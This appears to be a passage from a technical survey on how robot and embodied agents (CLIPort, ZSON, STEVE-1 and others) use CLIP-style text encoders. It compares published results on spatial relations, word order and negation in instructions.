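CLIPort, an imitation policy from 2021, receives each instruction as a single vector from CLIP's frozen text encoder. Its original training instructions mostly covered colours, shapes and object names. In later tests on instructions with spatial relations, its scores range from 0% to 99.5%. These tests differ in camera view, training data and the number of identical objects, so a low score alone is not evidence against the text encoder.

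### How CLIPort chooses where to pick and place

CLIPort's input is a picture of the table from directly above, with colour and depth. One network scores every pixel as a place to pick something up, and the robot picks at the highest-scoring one. Two more networks then extract features, one from a small crop around that pixel and the other from the whole picture. CLIPort slides the crop's features across the picture's in 36 rotations, and the best match gives the position and angle for putting the object down.

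Each network has two streams. The spatial stream learns from scratch and receives no text. The semantic stream starts from CLIP's frozen image encoder, which outputs a 7 × 7 grid of visual features, and enlarges the grid layer by layer. Learned layers reduce the sentence vector to one number $g_c$ for each visual channel $c$, and the network multiplies the features $v$ by it at every grid position $(x,y)$:

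$$v'_{x,y,c}=v_{x,y,c}\,g_c$$

It does this at three successive layers.

The factor $g_c$ is the same everywhere on the table. If one channel responds to bowls and another to cups, the instruction can strengthen the first and weaken the second, but it cannot favour one of two identical bowls. Favouring one requires a visual channel whose response already differs between them, such as a channel that responds to a bowl with a cup just in front of it.

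For the instruction "put the red block left of the bowl that is behind the cup", the pick network only has to find the red block. The place network has to find the cup, then the bowl behind it, then the space to the left of that bowl. Convolutional layers combine features from neighbouring positions, so they could do this in stages. One layer would highlight cups, the next would highlight bowls behind a cup, and the last would shift the highlight to the left. Without stages, the network would need far more channels. With ten kinds of object and four directions, using one channel per phrase would take 40 channels for a single relation and 1,600 for a nested pair.

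All of this requires the vector to record which relation goes with which object. "Put the red block behind the bowl that is left of the cup" has the same words but a different target. The colour probes did not test whether the vector distinguishes these two instructions.

CLIPort's training method can also interfere with direction words. To make better use of few demonstrations, it randomly shifts and rotates each picture along with the demonstrated points. If it turns a scene by 180° without changing the instruction, the correct point for "left of the bowl" ends up on the bowl's right. This did no harm in CLIPort's own rope task, where "front" and "back" refer to the corners of a three-sided frame that turns with the picture.

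*CLIPORT* acknowledges that the policy struggles with relations among several objects. One task is to fit shapes into holes described by phrases such as "the middle square hole". With 1,000 demonstrations and new colours, CLIPort scored 34.8%, and a version without language input scored 28.4%. The task also requires precise placement of unfamiliar shapes, so the small difference can't be attributed to the word "middle" alone.

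### More data helped, but a gap remained

*Learning Neuro-symbolic Programs for Language Guided Robot Manipulation* (Namasivayam, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIPort with a system that translates each instruction into a small program, with steps such as filtering objects by colour and finding those behind a given object. The system learned to do this from about 4,000 simulated scenes of three to five blocks, using only the instruction and the scene before and after the move.

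"Simple" instructions in this test identify blocks by their own features. "Complex" ones also use relations, as in "the block which is behind the green dice". The table gives the share of single-step instructions for which each system chose the right block and the right destination:

| System | Right block, simple | Right block, complex | Right place, simple | Right place, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
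| CLIPort | 55% | 32% | 47% | 26% |
| CLIPort, five times the data | 90% | 55% | 74% | 39% |
| Program-based system | 100% | 83% | 100% | 81% |

With the standard data, CLIPort barely did better on complex instructions than picking a block at random, which would be right 20% to 33% of the time. With five times as much data, it chose the right block on simple instructions nearly as often as its rival, but its accuracy still dropped by 35 points when the instructions included spatial relations.

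The competing system had a large advantage in this comparison, though, because it received the true bounding box of every block. CLIPort had to work from pixels, and from a less suitable view than the one it was built for. Namasivayam and colleagues note that CLIPort's performance depends heavily on objects keeping the same size and shape wherever they are in the image.

Their other comparison is more informative about relations. Their second baseline receives the same boxes as the program-based system but uses learned attention over the objects instead of a program. Neither model uses CLIP's text encoder. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true final positions of the moved blocks, this time including two-step instructions. On simple instructions the two models were about equal, with the attention model scoring 0.71 and the program-based system 0.73. On complex instructions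 the attention model fell to 0.31, while the program-based system reached 0.64. A network can therefore do badly on relations even when it uses no CLIP vectors.

The program's advantage also depended on accurate bounding boxes. When both models used a detector's boxes, they scored 0.20 and 0.24 on complex instructions.

### Marking the relevant objects

*Grounding Object Relations in Language-Conditioned Robotic Manipulation with Semantic-Spatial Reasoning* (Luo, Li and Wu, 2023) tested CLIPort on a harder task. Three of the six blocks on a table are identical, as are three of the six bowls. The robot might have to place a cyan block midway between "the front yellow block and the back gray bowl". CLIPort failed all 100 test cases, whether trained on 100 or 1,000 demonstrations.

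Luo and colleagues then gave CLIPort an extra input, a picture showing only the relevant objects. With the correct objects marked, its success rate rose to 45% after 100 demonstrations and 90% after 1,000. The sentence vector and the way it enters the network stayed the same. CLIPort could evidently learn to place a block between two objects when the picture showed which two.

CLIPort's score of zero shows that it had failed to learn something more basic about the task than the links between "front" and the block and between "back" and the bowl. If the vector had lost only those links, a policy that had learned the colours and both direction words, but matched the words to the objects at random, would be right at least half the time. Even a policy that ignored the directions and chose one yellow block and one grey bowl at random would be right one time in nine.

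Random rotation during training may be part of the reason. It makes "front" and "back" meaningless but does not affect the meaning of "midway between", so it would hurt ordinary CLIPort much more than the version with marked objects. Luo and colleagues do not report whether they turned it off.

In their complete system, a separate transformer chooses the objects to mark. It receives one CLIP feature per word, plus a picture and the position of each object, and learns from labels identifying the relevant objects. With 1,000 demonstrations and an off-the-shelf object detector, the system succeeded 30% of the time. Training the transformer on 100,000 demonstrations raised this to 65%, while the CLIPort part still used 1,000. Training CLIPort itself on more was impractical, so the fair comparison is between the system's 30% and CLIPort's zero.

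### Removing only the parser

*Object-centric Inference for Language Conditioned Placement* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the most useful ablation for judging the text vector. The robot already holds an object and must place it correctly among five others. Instructions refer to part of the table, one object or two objects, as in "left of the black sandal and behind the crayon box".

GPT-3, a language model, parses each instruction into pairs, each with a reference object and a relation, here (black sandal, left) and (crayon box, behind). CLIP, with small trained layers added, matches each pair to a picture of one object. A handwritten rule then turns the relation into a region of the table.

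Xu and colleagues trained all the methods on 2,000 scenes. Their versions allow a rough separation of what the parser contributes and what the object pictures contribute:

| Method | Separate object pictures | Parsed instruction | Success, familiar wording | Success, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPort, placement only | No | No | 15.50% | 11.25% |
| Image grid | No | Yes | 30.75% | 22.00% |
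| System without GPT-3 | Yes | No | 79.25% | 15.50% |
| Full system | Yes | Yes | 97.75% | 77.10% |

For familiar wording, the parser accounts for 18.5 points of the 82-point gap between CLIPort and the full system. Most of the rest probably comes from the object pictures, although the methods differ in other ways.

The system without GPT-3 encodes the whole instruction as one CLIP vector. The program supplies the number of reference objects to find, and a small network that learns the directions replaces the handwritten rule. With one reference object, this system succeeded 97.78% of the time, the same rate as the full system. The small network had no other source for the direction, so CLIP's vector must distinguish the eight direction phrases in a form the network can use, at least in short sentences from a fixed template. The colour probes could not provide such direct evidence.

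One relation requires no binding, however, because there is only one object for the direction to apply to. With two reference objects, the score without the parser fell to 63.18%, while the full system stayed at 96.82%. Suppose a model finds both objects and both directions but has to guess how they pair up. If the instructions choose the two directions independently, they match one time in eight, and the model succeeds with probability

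$$\frac18+\frac78\cdot\frac12\approx 0.56$$

The observed 63% is not far above this, as we would expect if the model mostly failed to recover the pairing. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that useful information becomes sparse in a long sentence, and a model that often missed one of the two objects could get a similar score. Their results do not count wrong objects and wrong directions separately. Even if the model did fail on the pairing, the vector may have contained the pairing, and the small network may have failed to learn how to recover it from 1,100 two-object examples.

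New wording caused a much larger drop. Without the parser, success on instructions about the table alone fell from 100% to 25.56%, even though these instructions have no second object and so nothing to pair. The training sentences came from a few templates, while the new ones used 25 expressions for the relations and varied the verbs and opening phrases. The training sentences were too uniform for the learned layers to learn from, and GPT-3 avoided this problem by converting most of the new expressions into familiar ones.

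### Parsing the instruction but keeping raw pixels

*Programmatically Grounded, Compositionally Generalizable Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compares CLIPort with a system called ProgramPort, without involving object detection. ProgramPort takes the same kind of picture as CLIPort and uses a similar network to place objects, but it uses language differently. A grammar parser splits "pack the blue hexagon in the orange box" into single concepts, and CLIP produces a heat map of the picture for each one. To find the blue hexagon, the program takes the lower of the "blue" and "hexagon" values at every pixel.

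Wang and colleagues tested both systems on combinations of concepts that had appeared only separately in training. After training on all ten original tasks with 1,000 demonstrations, they scored as follows:

| Instruction | CLIPort | ProgramPort |
|---|---|---|
| Pack a shape into a box of a given colour | 18.2 | 76.3 |
| Pack a shape into a box at a given location | 8.3 | 67.1 |

Both systems score nine or ten points lower when the instruction gives a location instead of a colour. CLIPort's main difficulty is with new combinations in general, and it is already far behind the other system when the instruction contains no location.

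CLIPort did better than ProgramPort on the rope task, with a best score of 94.1 against 89.1. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's trouble finding abstract spatial concepts such as "front" and "back" in a picture. *ReCLIP* (2022) supports this explanation, reporting that CLIP's similarity scores mostly failed to distinguish captions or images that differed only in whether one object was left of, right of, in front of or behind another. ProgramPort relies on those scores to interpret each concept, whereas CLIPort learns from demonstrations how to act on the vector for "front", which works even if no part of the picture resembles the word.

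### Relational tasks on which CLIPort does well

In *LINGO-Space*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) turned off random rotation when they gave CLIPort relational instructions. With only 100 training examples per task, CLIPort scored between 86.5% and 99.5% on eight tasks that involve "left", "right", "behind" or "front", so its network can compute such relations from raw pixels.

These scores are weaker evidence about language because each task used a single direction and Kim and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so a policy could learn to go left without using the word "left". In two other tasks, each instruction combined several relations, and CLIPort satisfied 87.5% and 84.8% of them on average. This suggests that a single sentence vector can support at least some relational instructions.

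CLIPort did much worse when the scene contained identical objects. For these tests, Kim and colleagues used a benchmark from Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2022), in *Differentiable Parsing and Visual Grounding of Natural Language Instructions for Object Placement*, which introduced ParaGon, a system that parses an instruction into a graph of objects and relations. The benchmark has nine placement relations, and the policies trained on 400 scenes:

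| System | One relation | Several relations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPort | 38.5% | 26.0% |
| ParaGon, retrained | 41.5% | 28.5% |
| LINGO-Space | 80.0% | 90.5% |

LINGO-Space uses ChatGPT to split the instruction, then narrows down the location one relation at a time using a graph of the detected objects. ParaGon also parses the instruction, but in this test it was only slightly better than CLIPort. Zhao and colleagues had reported 85.1% and 67.9% for ParaGon with their own training, so parsing was evidently not enough to make up for unsuitable training data.

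A relation can also be hard for reasons unrelated to grammar. In tasks with the single relation "close", CLIPort scored 38.5% with familiar colours and 18.5% with new ones. "Close to the bowl" is grammatically no more complex than "left of the bowl", but it allows a ring of positions around the bowl. A policy that copies single demonstrated points may learn that poorly.

### One vector or one for each word

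A sequence of word vectors could make nested relations easier to process, because a transformer can attend to "behind", "bowl" and "cup" together instead of extracting all three from a single vector. The transformer of Luo and colleagues works this way, but it also receives object positions and direct training on which objects matter, so its advantage over CLIPort does not show that word vectors help.

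*Perceiver-Actor* (2022) describes PerAct, a policy that processes the instruction and a 3D grid of the scene in one transformer. It outperformed agents that act on ordinary images and agents with 3D convolutional networks on a wide range of tabletop tasks. Those agents differ from PerAct in how they represent space, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the text format either. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is with the grasping model CROG, which did almost as well without its token vectors, but its instructions seldom need more than one relation.

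The encoder comparison in *CLIPORT* is limited in a different way because it replaces both of CLIP's encoders, the text encoder with DistilBERT and the image encoder with a network trained to classify photographs. On the task with shapes and holes, the score with new colours fell from 34.8% to 18.4%. Either change could have caused the drop, and because the shapes were also unfamiliar, the image encoder is at least as likely a cause as the text encoder.

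## Agents trained on image goals and then given text goals

CLIPort's policy learns from CLIP's text vectors, so it can adapt to whatever they contain. Some agents instead learn to reach goals shown in photographs or video clips and receive text goals only after training. This saves a great deal of work, because any view of a building or clip from a game can serve as a training goal without a written instruction. But it also means the policy is not trained on text vectors.

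### ZSON's switch from photographs to words

Majumdar and colleagues trained ZSON in 3D scans of 800 indoor environments. For each episode, a program picks a spot in a scan and takes a picture there, and CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector. The agent starts up to 10 metres away and receives this vector along with its own camera view. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Its reward depends on getting closer, stopping within a metre of the spot and facing the same way as the camera that took the picture. Training lasted 500 million steps.

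At test time, the program encodes the word "sofa" with CLIP's text encoder and gives the policy that vector instead of an image vector, without further training. ZSON found the named object in 31.3% of attempts in the Gibson test buildings, 25.5% in HM3D and 15.3% in MP3D, which has 21 kinds of object instead of six. An earlier method, also not trained to search for objects, reached 11.3% on Gibson. On HM3D, ZSON came fairly close to the 32.8% reached by a method trained on 40,000 human demonstrations, though it used none itself.

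There is much less evidence on compound goals. In one house, the agent ran five times for each of four goals: "bathroom sink", "kitchen sink", "sink and a toilet" and "sink and a stove". It went to the appropriate room, even when the goal only implied which room that was. Majumdar and colleagues give no success rates for such goals, and they suggest goals with attributes, such as "brown chair", but don't test them. A bag of words would also be enough for all four goals, because a photograph of a kitchen sink matches "kitchen" and "sink" in either order.

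Several of the reported failures seem to come from vision or exploration. When told to find a desk, the agent failed in all five runs, stopping at a table in three of them. It stopped near kitchen cabinets every time it looked for a dresser from one starting point.

### What a policy learns from image goals

An agent can reach the place shown in a photograph without recognising any of the objects in it. In *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on images reduced to their edges. It reached image goals about as often as ZSON's agent did, so matching the layout of walls and furniture was enough. They also found that CLIP classified most of the training goals as "wall" or "room" rather than as a common object. ZSON's success with text goals shows that its policy did learn something about objects, but its training only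 weakly encouraged this.

Sun and colleagues chose goal pictures that clearly show an object, relaxed the reward for matching the exact view, and gave the agent a second, frozen CLIP encoder for its camera. They also changed how text enters the system. Their program stores about 100,000 varied image vectors $v_i$ from training and replaces the text vector $z_T$ with a weighted average of them:

$$z_R=\sum_i \frac{e^{\tau\cos(z_T,v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(z_T,v_j)}}\,v_i$$

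A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the closest images. The policy therefore receives a mixture of image vectors, which is much closer to its training inputs. Together, these changes raised success on object names by 16.9 percentage points over ZSON.

Majumdar and colleagues also trained ZSON further with object goals and labelled scenes, and its success rate on HM3D rose from 25.5% to 49.6%. Some of that gain probably comes from learning to use text vectors, but the agent was also practising the test task itself, with the right reward, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the switch from images to text had lowered its success rate.

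### STEVE-1 and its learned translator

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to Minecraft but adds a translation step. It starts from VPT, a model that learned to play from 70,000 hours of video. Its goals come from MineCLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP embeds clips of 16 frames, which is less than a second of play.

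The training data need no instructions. A program picks a moment up to 200 steps ahead in a recording and uses the MineCLIP vector of the clip ending there as the goal for the steps that led to it. The policy trains on 54 million frames of this data and learns which actions lead to which clips.

A second network, the prior, turns MineCLIP's vector for a text into a plausible vector for a video. It learned from 2,000 hand-labelled clips and 50,000 more text-clip pairs. A program found those pairs by searching the recordings for the five clips closest to each of 10,000 texts. The policy receives only the prior's output.

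Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 robustly completes 12 of 13 early-game tasks, such as chopping a tree or collecting seeds. With suitable text prompts, it collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT without a goal. "Robustly" overstates its performance on the two tasks with several steps, building a tower and making planks. It succeeded at these 50% and 70% of the time, and only when it received video goals for each step in turn.

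Wording makes a large difference. The prompt "get dirt" yielded 9.2 blocks on average, while "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" yielded 26.7. The longer prompt is a list of related phrases with almost no grammar, and we would expect such a prompt to help if the system responds mainly to vocabulary. But it also contains more information about the task, so the result is only weak evidence of bag-of-words behaviour.

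Most of the language ability seems to come from MineCLIP. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every text containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training data, the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request. The prior can evidently handle words that were not in its training data, but it depends on MineCLIP to represent them usefully.

### "Kill a cow" and "hunt a cow"

Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, later tested STEVE-1 on hunting, with three verbs:

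| Verb in the prompt | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill" | 6% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| "Hunt" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Combat" | 0% | 6% | 4% | 7% |

"Hunt" never worked, although it means the same thing as "kill" here. The scores for "kill" are also very low, possibly because Jiang and Lu ran STEVE-1 in a different simulator and had to convert its actions. Both changes applied to all three verbs, so they do not explain why the verbs' scores differ.

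The text vector for "hunt a cow" can guide an agent trained to use such vectors. Jiang and Lu used reinforcement learning to train other agents with MineCLIP's text vectors as input, and these agents succeeded 16.1% of the time on the same four animals. But every training instruction began with "hunt", so the policy only had to distinguish the animals, and meaningless codes worked about as well (17.2%).

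The animal named in the prompt also had little effect on which animals STEVE-1 killed. In scenes with a llama, a horse, a spider and a mushroom cow, it killed the spider 73% of the time when told to. When the target was a llama, only 6.3% of the animals it killed were llamas. Jiang and Lu suspect that STEVE-1 inherited a habit of killing spiders from VPT. An agent with such a habit could fail at "kill the llama, not the spider" even if its goal vector represented the "not" correctly.

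Later developers have worked around the sensitivity to wording by hand. *MrSteve* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2024) adds a memory to STEVE-1 and uses two prompts for each task. To get beef, the program searches the memory for "near cow" and then prompts STEVE-1 with "kill cow", because a stored clip of the agent walking past a cow is a poor match for a description of killing one.

### Why training on images leaves text information unused

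The probes showed that CLIP's text and image vectors both record which colour belongs to which object, but along quite different directions. A policy trained on image vectors can learn to use only the image direction.

In the three-coordinate example from the section on swapped captions, that is the third coordinate, which is zero for both captions with swapped colours. The captions differ only on the second coordinate, which is zero for every image. The policy's response to the second coordinate is therefore as arbitrary as its response to "not" in the first section's toy encoder.

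Agents trained on image goals and then given text goals are more likely to lose word order and negation than the other designs. Systems that choose the best match by cosine similarity also miss this information, but engineers can correct the score. Imitation policies such as CLIPort can learn from demonstrations to use the direction in the text embedding that encodes it. Neither remedy works for ZSON's policy without further training on text goals.

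STEVE-1's prior could in principle fix the problem by carrying information from the text embedding over to the video embedding. A single matrix did something similar for CLIP's colour binding, but it needed training batches containing similar captions that it had to tell apart. Most of the prior's training pairs were chosen by MineCLIP similarity, so they tend to repeat MineCLIP's errors.

Adding text goals to the policy's training is not an easy solution either. Lifshitz and colleagues tried this with MineCLIP's text vectors, but the version trained only on video goals and paired with the prior did better. However, only about 2% of the goals in the mixed version were text, which may have been too few to learn from.

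The mismatch between text and image directions has been measured in CLIP, but its effect on these two agents is an inference. Neither Majumdar and colleagues nor Lifshitz and colleagues tested whether their policies can tell such pairs of texts apart.

### A room without a sofa

Negation would remain difficult even if text and images were better aligned. A photograph of a sofa is a good goal for "sofa", but "a room without a sofa" fits kitchens, bathrooms and empty halls, and no picture of these places shows that the sofa's absence is what matters. During training, ZSON often had to reach places without a sofa, but it was rewarded for reaching the location in the goal image, regardless of what was missing there.

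Suppose an encoder has axes for (room, sofa, stove, without), and "without" has a weight of only 0.2:

| Input | Vector | Similarity to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Text: "a room without a sofa" | (1, 1, 0, 0.2) | – |
| Photo of a living room with a sofa | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.99 |
| Photo of a kitchen | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.50 |

ZSON's policy would receive almost the same vector as for the living room, plus a small component that no image vector contains. It would probably look for the sofa. Sun and colleagues' method would remove that component, because it builds the goal entirely from image vectors. With $\tau=10$, the living room would get about 140 times as much weight as the kitchen.

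A better encoder might place the text at the average of all the rooms without sofas. If there are three kinds of such room, each with its own furniture axis, the average has a similarity of 0.82 with each of them and 0.61 with the living room. With 20 kinds, the similarities are 0.72 and 0.69, and the goal means little more than "room". A vector with a negative sofa coordinate would better separate the rooms without sofas from the living room, but no photograph in this example has a negative sofa coordinate, so the policy would not have been trained to respond to one.

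STEVE-1 first passes the text's MineCLIP vector through the prior. If MineCLIP shares CLIP's affirmation bias, its vector for "a room without a bed" is close to its vector for "a room with a bed", and the prior probably turns it into the vector of a clip showing a bed. Adding negated texts to the prior's training data could make this worse, because the search for the closest clips would pair texts like this one with clips of beds.

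One advantage of the prior is that it draws a sample instead of computing a fixed answer. A well-trained prior could therefore produce a kitchen goal one time and a hallway goal the next, without averaging them. The policy might still have trouble reaching either one, since its training goals were never more than about ten seconds away.

All of this is inference, because the tests of ZSON and STEVE-1 included no negated goals. The closest test, *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), pairs affirmative and negated instructions, but it tests robot policies built on vision-language models.

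A goal clip can sometimes convey that something should not happen. When STEVE-1 was given a clip of a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many of the clips found for training the prior were of this kind, so Lifshitz and colleagues moved the clips eight frames later to prevent this unwanted side effect. A video can show an action stopping short, which makes this case different from the absence of an object, such as a sofa that was never in the room.

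A simple workaround for a goal such as "a room without a sofa" would be to have a program find a stored picture that matches "room" but not "sofa" and use it as the goal. This would not work for "go to the kitchen without passing through the living room", because a picture of the kitchen does not show the route.

### Relational goals and pairs of images

*CoWs on PASTURE* (2022) tested relational goals in a related kind of system, using a benchmark where agents search for objects described by appearance or by position relative to other objects. The agents were good at finding uncommon objects but often struggled to use the descriptions. They locate objects with CLIP and explore by a fixed procedure, so the result concerns CLIP's matching and not a policy trained on image goals.

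*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) trains a robot arm on 47,000 recordings without instructions and 7,000 with them. It modifies CLIP to take two images, one from the start and one from the end of a recording, and fine-tunes it so that the vector for this pair is close to the vector for the instruction. An instruction such as "move the pan to the left" describes a change, which an image of the final scene alone cannot show.

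The robot did well on some new relational instructions that other methods almost always failed, including "place the knife in front of the microwave". Unlike ZSON's policy, the robot's policy also trains on instruction vectors, which fine-tuning adapts to the robot's tasks. The result shows that a policy trained on image goals can also follow relational text when text is part of the training. It is weaker evidence that the system uses word order, because a robot that recognised only "knife", "front" and "microwave" would be unlikely to try placing the microwave in front of the knife.

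Pairs of images can also represent the absence of an object that was there before. For "take the mug off the table", the first image contains a mug and the second does not, so the difference between them shows the requested change. "Do not move the mug" remains difficult, because the mug stays in place in almost every recording of another task.

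## Agents that learn "not" without a pretrained encoder

An agent trained without CLIP can still go to the object its instruction excludes. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that learned every word from scratch, by trial and error in a simulated room. After practising "not" with only six nouns, the agent was more likely to go to the excluded object than to the right one when "not" came with another noun it knew.

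### Six, 40 and 100 negated words

The agent has a first-person view of the room and 26 possible actions, such as moving, turning and gripping. One network processes the camera image, and an LSTM (a network that takes in a sequence one item at a time) processes the words of the instruction. Both learn only from the reward.

Each trial places two objects in the room, say a box and a book. For "find a box", the agent earns a reward by approaching the box and keeping its gaze on it. For "find [something that is] not a box", it has to go to the book instead. Training covers positive instructions for every object but negated instructions for only some. The test uses negated instructions for eight objects, including a cushion and a teddy, that training named only in positive instructions.

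| Nouns negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on newly negated nouns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With two objects in the room, guessing gives 50%. More negated nouns clearly helped, but the sets also differed in which objects they named. The medium set contains all six nouns from the small one, while the large set consists mostly of other objects, many of them furniture and household goods. The paper does not report how much these scores varied between runs.

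Hill and colleagues suspect that an agent trained on few nouns learns each negated phrase as a unit. "Not a box" then stands for a list of training objects, such as the book and the comb, and the agent has no such list for "not a cushion". This would explain guessing but not a score below 50%. In training, "cushion" appeared only in "find a cushion", so the agent had learned only to go to the cushion, which probably explains the lower score.

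The same design worked much better for a verb. An agent that had learned to find every object but to lift only 31 of them lifted 12 others on request with near-perfect accuracy. In "lift a rocket", the noun names the object to approach, whereas "not" reverses what the agent should do about the named object. That may be why agents generalized less well from 40 examples of "not" than from 31 of "lift".

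### Stopping training before the agent overfits

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the low scores to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to handle new ones. In their formal instruction language, "copper~" means "get something different from copper". They argue that an overfitted agent treats "copper~" as a single word for all the training objects except copper. Hill and colleagues had suspected this too, but León and colleagues also tested a remedy. During training, they regularly evaluated the agent on a validation set of six further objects and kept the version of the network that did best on it.

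The test of whether an agent follows its instructions uses maps with two objects, one that earns a reward and one that brings a penalty. If iron is rewarded and copper is penalized, "something different from copper" is a correct instruction and "something different from iron" is a misleading one. An agent that understands negation should score high with the correct instruction and low with the misleading one. An agent that ignores the instruction should score about the same with both.

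The table shows the results for a ResNet, the type of visual network Hill and colleagues used, after training with 20 objects. An agent that moves at random scores 1.

| Instruction and training | Correct instruction | Misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, trained to the end | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Positive, best version on the validation set | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Negated, trained to the end | 1.18 | 1.61 |
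| Negated, best version on the validation set | 3.09 | 1.26 |

Overfitting hardly affected positive instructions but removed the agent's ability to use negated ones. León and colleagues describe the overfitted agent as doing the opposite of what it was told. The averages suggest this, but they come from five runs with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.72, so the agent may simply have been insensitive to the negation. The benefit of stopping early is much larger, but its reliability is less certain because the paper reports the standard deviation of the 3.09 score as 0.49 in one place and 1.73 in another.

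The training scores of Hill and colleagues fit this account. Their agent was perfect on six negated nouns, which are easy to memorise, and made more mistakes on 100. But León and colleagues did not retrain that agent, and they used a different set-up. Their agents move around a flat grid with four actions. The objects are random patterns of pixels (iron and copper are only illustrations here), and the instruction is a picture of the object followed by a negation symbol. An agent can therefore match pictures without learning the object's name, which probably makes new objects easier to handle. The flat grid may make generalisation harder, though. When Hill and colleagues asked agents to put new objects on a bed, the agents succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room and 40% in a grid.

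Early stopping does not remove the need for enough negated examples. León and colleagues also used MiniGrid, a grid world with instructions in a separate text channel. As in the 3D room, agents trained on positive instructions for all objects but negated instructions for only some. With six objects negated in training, the ResNet agent scored 3.02 when given correct negated instructions and 2.97 when given misleading ones, so it was ignoring the instructions. With 20, it scored 5.05 with correct instructions and 0.20 with misleading ones. All these results come from versions chosen on a validation set.

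### When the text input stays the same

In MiniGrid, León and colleagues also changed the visual network while leaving the text channel as it was. The scores below are for negated instructions about new objects:

| Visual network | 6 objects, correct | 6 objects, misleading | 20 objects, correct | 20 objects, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.02 | 2.97 | 5.05 | 0.20 |
| Network from Atari research | 2.83 | 0.44 | 2.77 | 0.34 |
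| Network designed for this grid | 2.01 | 0.41 | 5.03 | 0.16 |

With six objects, the ResNet agent failed to follow the negated instructions, but the agents with the other two networks succeeded. An agent can therefore fail on "not" because of how it processes images, even though the failure looks like a language problem. The two successful networks scan the picture in steps that fit the grid's tiles. A robot's camera image has no tiles, so fitting the steps to them would not work for a robot.

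Later work found that the policy network matters as well. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, trained agents on instructions such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe". This negation is closer to a lasting prohibition such as "do not open the chest". A program checks the agent's position at every step and penalizes any violation, so the reward does not depend on similarity between vectors.

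Training included at least 200,000 different tasks, and the test used objects the agents had never encountered. In a control experiment, León and colleagues always rewarded the agents for avoiding one object until they reached another, but gave them either the full instruction, the goal alone, or a false instruction to go through the forbidden object. An agent that moves at random scores 12.5.

| Policy network | Full instruction | Goal alone | False instruction |
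|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layer | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Simple layer, separate goal branch | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, separate goal branch | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

PrediNet, a network that compares pairs of features, did no better with the full instruction than with the goal alone, so it was not using "avoid" correctly. Adding a separate goal branch fixed this. The goal branch combines the scene with the instruction and compresses the result to 16 numbers. The other branch processes the scene without the instruction, so it cannot learn to mark particular training objects as good or bad. This may be why the policy performs better with new objects.

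All these agents used the same image encoder design, which also processed the instructions because they were rows of pictures. The encoder therefore does not explain why PrediNet failed where the simple layer succeeded. Average rewards would have hidden this failure, because PrediNet and the simple layer scored almost the same, 38.0 and 37.8, on the full range of new instructions in the largest maps.

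### What going to the named object says about the encoder

A policy that goes to the excluded object is weak evidence that its text encoder fails to encode negation if the policy's training paired "not" with few or no nouns. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026), OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a language model, mostly carried out forbidden tasks, but none of its fine-tuning instructions contained a negation. We would expect much the same result with a perfect encoder. This problem doesn't affect systems that pick the best match by cosine similarity, such as the CLIP search in ConceptGraphs, because they have no policy that needs training on negation.

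Accuracy on the training instructions is more informative. Suppose an encoder gives "find a box" and "find something that is not a box" the same vector. In a given room, the agent then goes to the box with the same probability $p$ for both instructions. It is right with probability $p$ for the first and $1-p$ for the second, so its average accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p+(1-p)}{2}=\frac12$$

The agent with six negated nouns reached 100% in training, so its encoder must have distinguished the negated instruction from the positive one. If a policy learns positive instructions but cannot learn the negated ones it is trained on, despite plenty of practice, its encoder may well be unable to tell the two apart.

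When a policy learns the negated instructions it was trained on but fails with new nouns, the cause is hard to identify. Training may have included too few negated nouns, or the encoder may represent "not" too differently from noun to noun (see the section on frozen sentence embeddings). Hill and colleagues trained the encoder and policy together on the same few phrases, so we cannot tell from their agents' scores which of the two failed to generalise.

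More negated demonstrations would not settle the question if the test reused the training instructions. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* reports large gains from such demonstrations in robot policies, but its test appears to use the same 13 negated instructions as its training.

### Changing only the encoder

We can separate the two causes by changing only the encoder and keeping the policy, training data and test the same. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) did this for synonyms in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. Their agent learned instructions such as "put a mug on the tray" in a room with three movable objects, a bed and a tray. The test replaced one or both nouns, as in "put a cup on the box". A random placement is right 17% of the time.

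| Text encoder | Training instructions | Synonym for the object | Synonym for the destination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors, averaged | 99% | 59% | 22% | 15% |
| BERT, averaged | 99% | 94% | 74% | 57% |
| BERT with a trained attention layer | 99% | 93% | 67% | 47% |
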